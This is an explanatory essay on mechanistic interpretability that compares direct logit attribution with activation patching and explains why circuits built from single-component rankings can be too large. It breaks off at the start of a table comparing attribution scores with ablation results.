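# Are circuits found by direct logit attribution too large, and how should the cut-off for component importance be chosen?

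## What is a circuit, and what does direct logit attribution measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. In much of the work on language models, researchers pick a narrow behaviour, score the model's internal parts by how much each contributes to it, and keep the highest-scoring parts, which they call a circuit. The size of the circuit depends on how they score the parts and where they set the cut-off.

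The models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks are the components researchers usually score. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed that each component reads the vector and adds its output to it, rather than overwriting it, and that the heads within a layer do so independently of one another. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises this sum and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one row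 for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one raw score per token, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, provided the field's standard example, the indirect-object task. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The average difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

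They then treated the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. A circuit is a subset of this graph that carries out the behaviour, and a study may list its components or its edges. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer attention away from "John". The name-mover heads, near the end of the model, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

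### The formula

Direct logit attribution (DLA) exploits the fact that the final vector is a sum. Write $e$ for the embedding at the last position and $c_j$ for what component $j$ adds there, so that the final vector is $x = e + \sum_j c_j$. The final normalisation divides $x$ by one number, $\rho$, which is the root-mean-square size of $x$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Researchers fold the gain into the unembedding row of the token they care about. If $u_y$ is that adjusted row for token $y$, then

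$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{u_y \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_j \frac{u_y \cdot c_j}{\rho}.$$

The DLA score of component $j$ is its own term, $u_y \cdot c_j / \rho$. It is positive when the component pushes the token up and negative when it pushes the token down. For the difference between two tokens, say $y$ = "Mary" and $y'$ = "John", the score becomes

$$\frac{(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot c_j}{\rho}.$$

A component that raises the logits of both names equally gets zero under the second formula. This is a large part of why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the logit difference as a measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

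GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts a mean and adds a learned constant. The logit difference is still a sum of separate terms, but the constant's term belongs to no component and can be large. Nanda found in *Attribution Patching* that on the indirect-object task it favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, compared with a total difference of about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels it.

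Direct logit attribution (DLA) draws on two earlier ideas. Elhage and colleagues expanded small attention-only transformers into a sum of end-to-end paths, each of which adds its own amount to the logits. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents DLA as an extension of the logit lens to single components.

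For any one prompt, the sum is exact apart from rounding. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used this to check their code. Their models read a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and must label a new one. In Qwen3-4B, the terms added up to the model's margin between the two labels with a mean error of 0.045 nats. For single-token labels, a margin in nats equals the logit difference. The average margin was +0.68. Heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLP blocks contributed −0.11.

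Removing a component would also change $\rho$, so the component's term can differ from what the logit would lose without it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, judged this change small for most components of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, but warned that the approximation may fail in the last few layers, which contribute most of the vector's size. The formula can also credit a component that does not affect the logit. If a component writes along the direction in which the final vector already points, its output only lengthens the vector, and the normalisation undoes the lengthening. In *READ* (2026), which studies video classifiers, the relevant part of the readout direction is 32–44% of the whole, so the misplaced credit may not be negligible.

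*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) holds the scale at its value from the actual run, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves the normalisation out of its formula. Leaving out $\rho$ cannot change the ranking of components on a single prompt, because $\rho$ divides every term equally, but it does change how much each prompt counts in an average. The ranking can change if the learned gain is left out.

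### Direct and total effect

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits the logits for a head with output $a$ into $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $R(a)$ is everything the model computes after $a$ enters the residual stream. DLA measures only the first term, which is the direct effect. The indirect effect is the change in the second term when $a$ changes, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

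An experimenter can separate a component's direct effect from its indirect effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swaps a component's output just before the final normalisation, so the swap cannot affect any other component, and takes the resulting change as the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

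In the indirect-object circuit, this difference determines which heads stand out. Wang and colleagues changed only each head's direct route to the logits, which in their version could pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. Five late heads stood out, of which three (the name movers) favored the correct name and two opposed it. The S-inhibition heads did not stand out, because they work by changing where the name movers attend. Their contribution reaches the logits through the name movers' outputs, so DLA attributes it to the name movers.

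Gao and Gao's measurements in Qwen3-4B give a rough idea of how much a component's direct effect can differ from its total effect. In this model, "reader" heads collect the matching labels, and later heads write much of that information into the logits. When the new sentence's correct label flips, the margin changes by 1.33 nats, and the readers' direct terms account for 0.36 of that, roughly a quarter. On a shorter version of the task, Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty readers from one prompt into the same prompt with the correct label flipped, and let the rest of the model respond. This produced 1.08 of the 1.80-nat change, or 60%.

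A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

### Three scores that share a vocabulary

Papers use the word "attribution" for scores that answer different questions.

| Score | Procedure | Cost for one prompt or pair | Effects covered |
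|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Project each component's output onto a token's direction | One forward pass for all components | Direct only |
| Single-component patching | Replace one component's output and let the model recompute | One forward pass for each component | Direct and indirect |
| Attribution patching | Estimate the effect of patching from gradients | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Direct and indirect, approximately |

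DLA changes nothing in the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that applies the same sum to models that output a reward instead of a token, calls this kind of attribution "purely observational". Patching is an experiment on the model, so its result includes how later components respond. It needs a separate run for each component, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the compute required therefore grows in proportion to the number of components. The result also depends on the state of the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the patching score mixes the effect that runs through the component with interactions between it and other components.

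Attribution patching is meant to save time. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, it is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy apply it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, which slower methods can then check.

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026), the study that reported oversized circuits, uses "Direct Logit Attribution" to mean patching a component out and measuring how the logit changes. Under the definitions above, this is single-component patching. It measures a total effect, so findings about it don't automatically apply to the projection formula.

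### Removing components, and testing what is left

Patching one component and testing a whole circuit both require choosing what to put in place of an output. Researchers call this replacement ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a set of reference inputs. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output from one other prompt, such as one with a different right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer such paired prompts because the experimenter controls exactly what differs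 and the model stays closer to its normal range.

The choice of replacement can determine whether a test works. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads (and the late MLP blocks) and replaced every other head's output at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the margin on one set of labels fell from +1.13 to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads instead gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish their circuit from a random one or from no circuit. With replacements from matched prompts, it could, and a slightly larger set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin.

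Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $F(M)$ the average logit difference for the full model.

*Faithfulness* asks that $F(C)$ be close to $F(M)$. Their 26 heads fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56, and so recovered 87%.

A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the behaviour uses. Faithfulness cannot establish this, as Wang and colleagues found when they ablated all the name movers at once and lost only 5% of the logit difference because backup heads took over. They therefore required the circuit and the full model to have similar logit differences after any set of the circuit's components is removed from both. Removing random sets produced only small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so their circuit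 is not complete by their own standard. Other studies, including van Breda and Acar's, use a simpler test in which they ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour fails. This test is much easier to pass, since ablating a single indispensable component can break the behaviour.

*Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary members. Wang and colleagues' formal test is lenient because a head only has to matter after some set of other heads has been removed. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time from the intact model and found none that was necessary. In Qwen3-4B, the removal that lowered the margin most lowered it by 0.14 nats. They describe whole populations of heads instead of a minimal list.

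Minimality is the only criterion that penalizes a large circuit. The full model is perfectly faithful and complete, and adding components to a circuit usually improves faithfulness and completeness, except when those components are heads that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that researchers, themselves included, often claim only to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

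### Where the list stops

None of the three scores yields a circuit by itself. Lieberum and colleagues applied DLA to Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks and sorted the results. They saw a few components with moderately large scores, followed by a long tail of small ones. They kept the top 45, which account for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, and patching those 45 jointly recovered most of the model's performance on the task. This is evidence that the 45 are sufficient for the final step of the computation. But a 70% or 90% threshold would have given a circuit of a different size, and the scores in the tail fall smoothly, so there is no obvious place to stop.

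## Where does the finding that these circuits are too large come from?

The finding comes from a study by van Breda and Acar, published in February 2026, which was the first circuit analysis of a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of recovering a formula from data points. Most of the study concerns PATCHES, a new method for finding circuits. They compared it with direct logit attribution, by which they mean patching out one component at a time.

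Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) introduced the model, NeSymReS, in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*. An encoder with 11 million parameters turns a set of input-output pairs into a latent representation. A decoder with 13 million parameters then generates the formula one symbol at a time from that representation and the symbols generated so far. It outputs a placeholder for each numerical constant, and a standard optimiser fits the constants afterwards. Van Breda and Acar used equations without constants, and the model recovered 61.3% of a sample of 10,000.

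The circuits come from the encoder, which has six layers. Each layer has two attention blocks in sequence, and each block has eight heads and an MLP, for a total of 108 components. The smallest reported circuit has 47 components, or 40% of the model, and the largest has 91, or 78%. These percentages fit a total of 117 components, which the model would have if it also included an output block of the same shape.

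Each circuit is meant to explain how the model chooses one operator, such as sine, at the point in the formula where it belongs. Van Breda and Acar studied eight operators and generated 500 equations for each, 100 for finding the circuit and 400 for testing it. The equations for sine contain no cosines, so that a circuit for one does not include components for the other.

### How PATCHES searches

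A model with 117 components has about 10^35 possible circuits, so PATCHES samples them. Each candidate is a mask that marks every component as kept or patched. In each of 250 generations, the search draws 40 masks from a probability distribution, scores them and shifts the distribution toward the best ones, which gives 10,000 masks in total. It also learns which components tend to do well together, but this starts only after the first ten generations, to keep the early candidates varied. The score, called fitness, favours masks that keep few components, and a penalty of 100 applies when a circuit misses its performance target.

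That target depends on what replaces a patched output and on how performance is measured. The replacement can be the output's average, its value on an equation without the operator, or its value on an equation with a related operator (such as cosine instead of sine). Van Breda and Acar measured performance by either accuracy, mainly whether the right operator is among the model's top three predictions, or a normalised logit score. They chose the top three because the model normally keeps several candidate formulas as it writes.

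A circuit counts as faithful if it performs within 0.1 of the full model, and as complete if patching it out brings performance below 0.25. The paper sets both tolerances empirically. It does not test minimality separately, on the grounds that the search enforces it.

### What the search found

Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits, of which 13 met all three criteria. Their main example is sine, using mean patching and measuring accuracy. The full model ranks sine in its top three for every test equation, while the fully patched model never does. A circuit of 57 components restores accuracy to 100%, and patching only those 57 reduces it to zero.

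Many of the failures are due more to the patching than to the circuits. Seven of the 12 circuits in the main results did not meet the completeness limit, but in six of those cases the fully patched model was already above it. Addition is so common in the training data that the model defaults to it. Even with every component resampled, addition is still in the top three 99% of the time. With mean patching, the search returned circuits with no components for addition and multiplication, and these circuits were left out.

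To check whether their circuits were compact, they ran a second search called iterative patching, which *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) had used on GPT-2 small. The search starts from the whole model and patches one component at a time, from the last layer to the first and then back again. It permanently removes a component if performance stays above a threshold with that component patched. The sweeps continue until one removes nothing. Each decision depends on which components have already been removed, so an early removal can prevent the search from finding a smaller circuit.

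The table gives the number of components each search kept with mean patching and accuracy.

| Operator | PATCHES | Iterative patching |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61 | 75 |
| Exponential | 58 | 75 |
| Logarithm | 50 | 87 |
| Power | 88 | 99 |
| Sine | 57 | 56 |
| Tangent | 65 | 79 |

Van Breda and Acar ran both searches on 24 combinations of operator, replacement and measure. Iterative patching gave the larger circuit in 22 of them, with an average of 83 components against 66. The circuits were the same size in one combination, and iterative patching gave the smaller circuit in the other, on sine, by one component.

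PATCHES does not always find the smallest circuit either. A search for a sine circuit using the logit score found one with 52 components. It also passes the accuracy test, with a top-three score of 100% on the test equations and zero when the circuit is patched out. The 57-component circuit therefore has at least five more components than the task requires, and the sizes PATCHES reports are best read as upper bounds.

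In practice, the faithfulness test also sets only a minimum level of performance. The 50-component logarithm circuit passes, but its first choice is correct 66% of the time, compared with about 30% for the full model. It therefore does not closely reproduce what the full model does. The 57-component sine circuit passes on accuracy, but its logit score is 0.51, compared with 0.70 for the full model, so it would fail if the test used that measure.

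### The attribution test

For their version of direct logit attribution, van Breda and Acar patched out each component of the intact encoder in turn and ranked the components by how much the logit changed. They then started from a fully patched model and restored components in that order, largest change first, until performance met the same targets used for PATCHES.

With the sine operator and mean patching, performance did not improve at all over the first 50 components and reached the target only once nearly the whole encoder had been restored. Resample patching produced gains earlier but still needed many components, and the exponential operator showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that the method systematically includes far more components than necessary, whatever the operator or kind of patching. That conclusion is broad for a test of two of the eight operators, with 100 equations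 for each setting.

They wrote that it is unclear how to define a cut-off for such a ranking. They reused the PATCHES thresholds to make the comparison fair, but acknowledged that this choice "remains inherently arbitrary" and that other thresholds could give circuits of a markedly different size.

### One name for two procedures

Most papers use "direct logit attribution" to mean the projection, whose terms add up. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* further splits each head's term by the prompt position the head read from. Patching scores generally don't add up this way.

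Van Breda and Acar cite *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025) as an example of direct logit attribution. Liu, Mao and Wen call their method activation patching, and they ran it in the other direction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a query with an irrelevant document, replaced one activation with its value from a run with a relevant document, and measured how far the model moved back toward answering "yes".

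Two heads stood out at the last token, one in layer 15 and one in layer 31. As a separate check, Liu and colleagues projected both onto the vocabulary, which is direct logit attribution in the usual sense. The top token for the layer-31 head was consistently "yes" or "no", while the top tokens for the layer-15 head looked close to random. They guess that the layer-15 head guides later layers, which turn its output into an answer. Ranking by patching would put both heads near the top, but ranking by projection could easily miss the layer-15 head.

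Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, measured how far the two procedures disagree. They removed what a layer, an attention block or an MLP had written at one position, reran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit (relative to the average logit). The correlation between this change and the projection score was between 0.04 and 0.13 in SmolLM3-3B, and between 0.12 and 0.18 in OLMo3-7B. These figures are averages over all layers, and the two procedures should agree better near the output, where fewer later components can respond to the removal. Gu and colleagues also scored whole blocks, so their figures may not hold for single heads. With correlations this low, a poor result for one procedure is weak evidence about the other.

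The projection would not work for NeSymReS, because the logits are computed from the decoder's residual stream, and encoder heads do not write to it. The decoder has to read the encoder's output first, so every encoder component has a direct effect of zero. Multiplying an encoder head's output by a symbol's unembedding vector would still give a number, but it would mean very little. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns about a milder form of this mistake within a single stack of layers. If a component acts mainly through later ones, its output has to pass through their weight matrices before it reaches the vocabulary. Projecting that output directly measures a side effect and gives an "illusory" interpretation.

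Van Breda and Acar's scores come from patching, so they measure causal effects, even though the paper concludes that direct logit attribution mostly captures correlational features rather than causal ones. That criticism would fit the projection better. The problem with the patching scores is that each measures the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact model, which does not show whether a small circuit needs that component.

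### What the component count measures

Each circuit consisted of the top-ranked components, with the cut-off set by a performance target. No score threshold was used, so a badly chosen one cannot explain why the circuits were too large. The size of such a circuit depends heavily on the lowest-ranked component needed to meet the target. If that component is ranked 110th, the circuit has at least 110 components, even if the ranking is otherwise excellent. A circuit containing nearly the whole model could therefore result from a ranking that is mostly wrong or from one that misplaces a few essential components.

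A looser target would shrink the circuit, as the authors say, but it would shrink the PATCHES circuits too. Using one target for both makes the comparison fair in that respect, but PATCHES still has an advantage because it searches directly for masks that pass the test, while the ranking is fixed before the test begins.

The score also measures the loss from removing one component from an intact encoder, while the test measures the gain from adding that component to an encoder in which almost everything is patched. A component may matter a great deal in the first case and have no effect in the second, for instance because it works only together with others that are still patched. NeSymReS has many such dependencies. In each layer, one attention block moves information from the data points into 50 learned vectors, and a second moves information from those vectors back to the data points, so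 the first block's output is useful only through the second. Iterative patching avoids some of this mismatch by testing each component in the partly patched model. This may be part of why its circuits, though larger than those of PATCHES, are much smaller than the whole encoder.

The flat start of the curve is weaker evidence against the ranking than it looks. The smallest sine circuit in the study has 52 components, so even an ideal order might not reach the target much before the 50th component. An ideal order would probably show some partial gain by then, and this ranking showed none, which counts against it. But a random order, the natural control, could well be flat for the first 50 components too in a network built like this one. The lack of an early gain does not show that those 50 components are unimportant.

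The circuits for sine are roughly twice as large as they need to be, with nearly 117 components against 52 to 57. The excess could not have been much larger, because the encoder's circuits are already so dense. Van Breda and Acar attribute this density to the model's vocabulary of about 20 symbols, which they think forces it to spread each operator over many shared components. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the vocabulary. The small vocabulary also affects the accuracy measure, because three random guesses out of 20 would include the right symbol 15% of the time, not far below the completeness limit of 25%.

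Language models may be different. In three studies of them, no ranking led to a circuit that included most of the model. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, although they did not count MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues' 45 components, ranked by projection, were less than 1% of Chinchilla's total. Liu and colleagues ablated 80 of Llama's 1,024 heads, the top 20 at each of four positions, and the model's score at judging relevance fell from 0.91 to 0.47, around the level of guessing. Ablating 80 random heads made no difference. However, they never tested whether their 80 heads could do the task alone, and they say they can't claim sufficiency or minimality. Under van Breda and Acar's test, their list might have grown much longer.

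Van Breda and Acar reply that high density isn't unique to equations, and point to Lan and colleagues' circuits for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3" or "January February March". Lan and colleagues used a different target, 80% of the full model's logit difference, so the densities are only loosely comparable. A large circuit can also depend mostly on a few of its components. In Lan and colleagues' circuits, only four attention heads, along with several MLP blocks, each reduced performance by more than 20% on all three of the tasks studied when removed.

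## Why does a ranking of single components misjudge what a task needs?

A ranking usually scores each component while all the others work normally, as in van Breda and Acar's test, but a circuit has to work with everything outside it ablated. This difference matters because components cancel, replace and depend on one another. If they contributed independently, the top of the ranking would be the best circuit of its size. These interactions cause different errors in direct logit attribution (DLA, which in this section always means the projection) and in single-component patching.

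### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a component W adds 5 to the correct token's logit. A later component E reads W's output and writes most of it back with the opposite sign, which subtracts 4.6. Together they add only 0.4. Ranking components by absolute DLA score still puts both W and E above a component that adds 1, even though that component raises the logit more than the pair does.

Patching corrects the rank of W but not of E. Removing W leaves E with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.4. Removing E leaves W's full 5 in place, so the logit rises by 4.6 and E still ranks near the top. A circuit that includes W must therefore also include E to stay close to the full model. If the circuit leaves out W, the logit is only 0.4 lower, whether or not E is included.

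Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, gave an early demonstration of this kind of erasure in a 4-layer language model. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the residual stream $a$ at each later point, using the ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they erased about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the information these heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure really was a response to the first head.

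They then applied DLA to the difference between the model's top two predictions. The first head's contribution and the erasing heads' response to it had a correlation of −0.70. The fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution that DLA credited to the first head.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts whose answers lie along the direction this head writes. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". DLA gives the head substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top", but the head pushes toward "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. When the researchers fed it unrelated text, its score hardly changed, while the same swap greatly changed the scores of other high-scoring heads.

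Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which cancels a constant push like this. The indirect-object studies already do this by swapping the names, so this error is probably more serious in analyses of single prompts.

That experiment covered one head in one small model, but larger models show something similar. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity averaged about −0.2. Independent random vectors of the same dimension would average zero, and a value below −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer removed some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

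Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers and did not project the results onto tokens, so their measurements don't show how far off DLA scores are. The effect is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, while the components with the largest direct effects tend to come later. Still, much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2, which was one of the two model families without the pattern. Cancellation may therefore be a bigger problem in newer models than the GPT-2 work suggests.

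### Components that can replace each other

Now suppose that either of two heads can supply 3 logits, and that the second is inactive while the first is working. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other supplies the 3 logits, but removing both lowers the output logit by 3. Patching the heads one at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, below a component that contributes 0.1. DLA gives the active head a score of 3 and its backup a score of zero.

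This can make a circuit much too large. A faithful circuit needs one of the two heads, but a patching ranking puts both at the bottom. To include either one, the cut-off has to move almost to the end of the list, which also adds every component ranked above that head to the circuit.

The indirect-object circuit contains a real example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the direct contribution of a documented backup name mover to the logit difference. This contribution rose from +0.07 in the intact model to +0.21 after the primary name movers were removed, while that of a random head stayed near +0.01.

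Redundancy can be more diffuse in large models. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then continues correctly. They measured the lead of the written sign's logit over the other sign's. In Qwen-2.5-72B, they removed the part of each of five late MLP blocks' outputs that lies along a "sign direction". On determinant problems, removing it from all five blocks at once cut the lead by 2.52 logits. Removing it from a single block cut the lead by at most 0.46, so the five separate effects add up to at most 2.30. Llama-3.3-70B was less redundant. On calculus problems, one block alone accounted for 3.46 of a joint effect of 7.09.

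Researchers usually describe self-repair as a reaction, in which one component fails and others step in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are at work all along. They model the contribution of a downstream component $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of an upstream signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when an experimenter neutralises the signal and −1 when they reverse it. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight.

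A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in a normal run and +1 when the upstream signal is gone. If the upstream component adds 5 directly, ablating it removes those 5 but raises the counterweight's contribution by 3, so the logit falls by only 2. The counterweight's contribution rises because the ablation removes the signal that made it suppress the logit, without any component switching on.

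Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. They examined 81 downstream units, most of them much smaller than a head, and 68 responded reliably to the upstream signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. This ratio doesn't describe the models as a whole, because they had selected units that write words about truth or falsity. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach fit the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

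Rushing and Nanda had earlier attributed part of self-repair to the final normalisation, which can amplify the remaining contributions after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. However, they reversed a signal instead of deleting a component. Reversing a signal need not shrink the final vector, so normalisation could matter more under ordinary ablation.

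Their account may not cover all self-repair either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally push down the token the model is about to predict lost almost all of their effect. Hiding the retrieval heads' direct output from selected later heads also weakened the suppressing heads, but the backup heads barely responded. Some backup behaviour therefore seems to depend on an indirect path through the model.

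If Ahmad and colleagues are right, patching scores also depend on the replacement value. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set $\lambda$ to a value that researchers don't choose and that varies from prompt to prompt, so two studies could rank the same component differently because they moved its signal by different amounts.

### Components that work only together

Suppose three components form a chain that contributes 6 logits, and each one is useless without the other two. Removing any of them loses all 6 logits, so patching correctly ranks all three at the top. But if we build the circuit up from a fully ablated model, restoring the first two components gains nothing, and restoring the third gains all 6.

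A ranking is more misleading when chains and backups occur together. If the third component in the chain has a good backup, removing it might have an effect of only 0.2, which could put it 60th in the ranking. As components are added in ranked order, performance would then stay flat through the 59th and jump at the 60th, although 57 of the 60 would be unnecessary. A few such cases could produce the long flat curve that van Breda and Acar found in their symbolic regression model.

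*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these cases by how a component combines the inputs it receives from several earlier ones. An AND gate needs every input, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input makes its own contribution. The table shows each gate with two inputs that together contribute 6 logits. A circuit counts as complete here if it passes the simpler test, in which removing it makes the behaviour fail.

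| Gate | Loss from removing one input | Gain from restoring one input | Inputs a faithful circuit needs | Inputs a complete circuit needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 6 | 0 | Both | Either one |
| OR | 0 | 6 | Either one | Both |
| ADDER | 3 | 3 | Both | Both |

A ranking based on removal misses OR gates, and a ranking based on restoration misses AND gates. The last two columns show that what a task needs also depends on the test. The second input to an OR gate is unnecessary if the circuit only has to reproduce the behaviour but essential if removing the circuit has to destroy the behaviour, so no single ranking can place that input correctly for both tests.

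A search that updates the model as it goes, such as iterative patching, avoids part of this problem. At an OR gate, removing the first input causes no loss, so the search discards it. The second input is then indispensable and stays in the circuit. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search.

Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They labelled an edge AND if only removal identified it, OR if only restoration did, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did considerably more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage.

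These results partly follow from how they sorted the edges. The sources of the edges are a better sign that the gates are real. The inputs to an OR gate were almost always heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, as one would expect of backups, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different roles.

Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of intervention in one search and compared circuits with equal numbers of edges, from 100 to 5,000. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from removal alone, but taking them out of the model did more damage. The removal-based circuits therefore lacked edges that could support the behaviour when others were taken out.

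Real components aren't simply on or off, and most will fall somewhere between these types. ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than the other two, which helps because a ranking works when contributions are purely additive. The errors come from the non-additive remainder, and a strict performance target can make a circuit depend on that remainder even when it is small.

### Components that act through others

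DLA also misses components that work only by changing what later components do, such as the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit. Suppose the model in the erasure example, where W contributes 5 and E contributes −4.6, also has a head N that copies the right answer and contributes 4. Another head, S, determines where N attends but writes nothing in the answer's direction, so it contributes 0. The full model's total is 5 − 4.6 + 4 + 0 = 4.4.

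W, E and N have the largest DLA scores by magnitude. A circuit of these three produces only 0.4 of the 4.4 logits, or 9%, because N cannot find the answer when S is ablated and so contributes nothing. S and N alone produce 4.0, or 91%. The DLA circuit is too large because it includes W and E, whose effects mostly cancel, and too small because it lacks S. To reach a 90% target, the cut-off would have to be low enough to include S, which ranks below every component with a direct effect.

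The 2023 study of Chinchilla found a mild version of this. Lieberum and colleagues patched each of the 45 components they had selected by DLA, and found that total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat". One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested. This head gathers information from the text of the right answer, and later heads use that information to find the matching letter. The comparison covered only those 45 components, so it couldn't reveal any that DLA had missed.

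Their joint patching of all 45 components was also an easier test than ablating everything else. The patched-in outputs came from a run of the intact model, so the good result doesn't show that the 45 could compute the answer without the other components.

Patching captures indirect effects, but it can still miss components that explain how a circuit works. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this to the method's definition of causation, under which A causes B only if B would not have happened without A. This test misses backups, because when two causes are each sufficient, neither passes. It can also miss causes in a chain. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

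Mueller found a practical case in Pythia-70M, where an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included an internal feature that represents "the next item" but nothing that explained where this feature came from. Mueller reran the search with the feature's activity as the target instead of the model's output, and found earlier features for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. A circuit may therefore have to be bigger to explain how the model reaches its answer than to reproduce the answer, but Mueller warns that keeping every local dependence of this kind would make circuits unreadably large.

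### How far DLA and ablation disagree

Agarwal and colleagues' sign-error study has some of the clearest measurements, because it shows that DLA errs in both directions. They applied DLA to the written sign's lead and then ablated individual heads by setting them to zero. They ran the ablation twice, using the same cases both times for Phi-4 and new cases the second time for Gemma-3-27B.

| Head and task | DLA score | Change in lead, first ablation | Change in lead, second ablation |
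|---|---|---|---|
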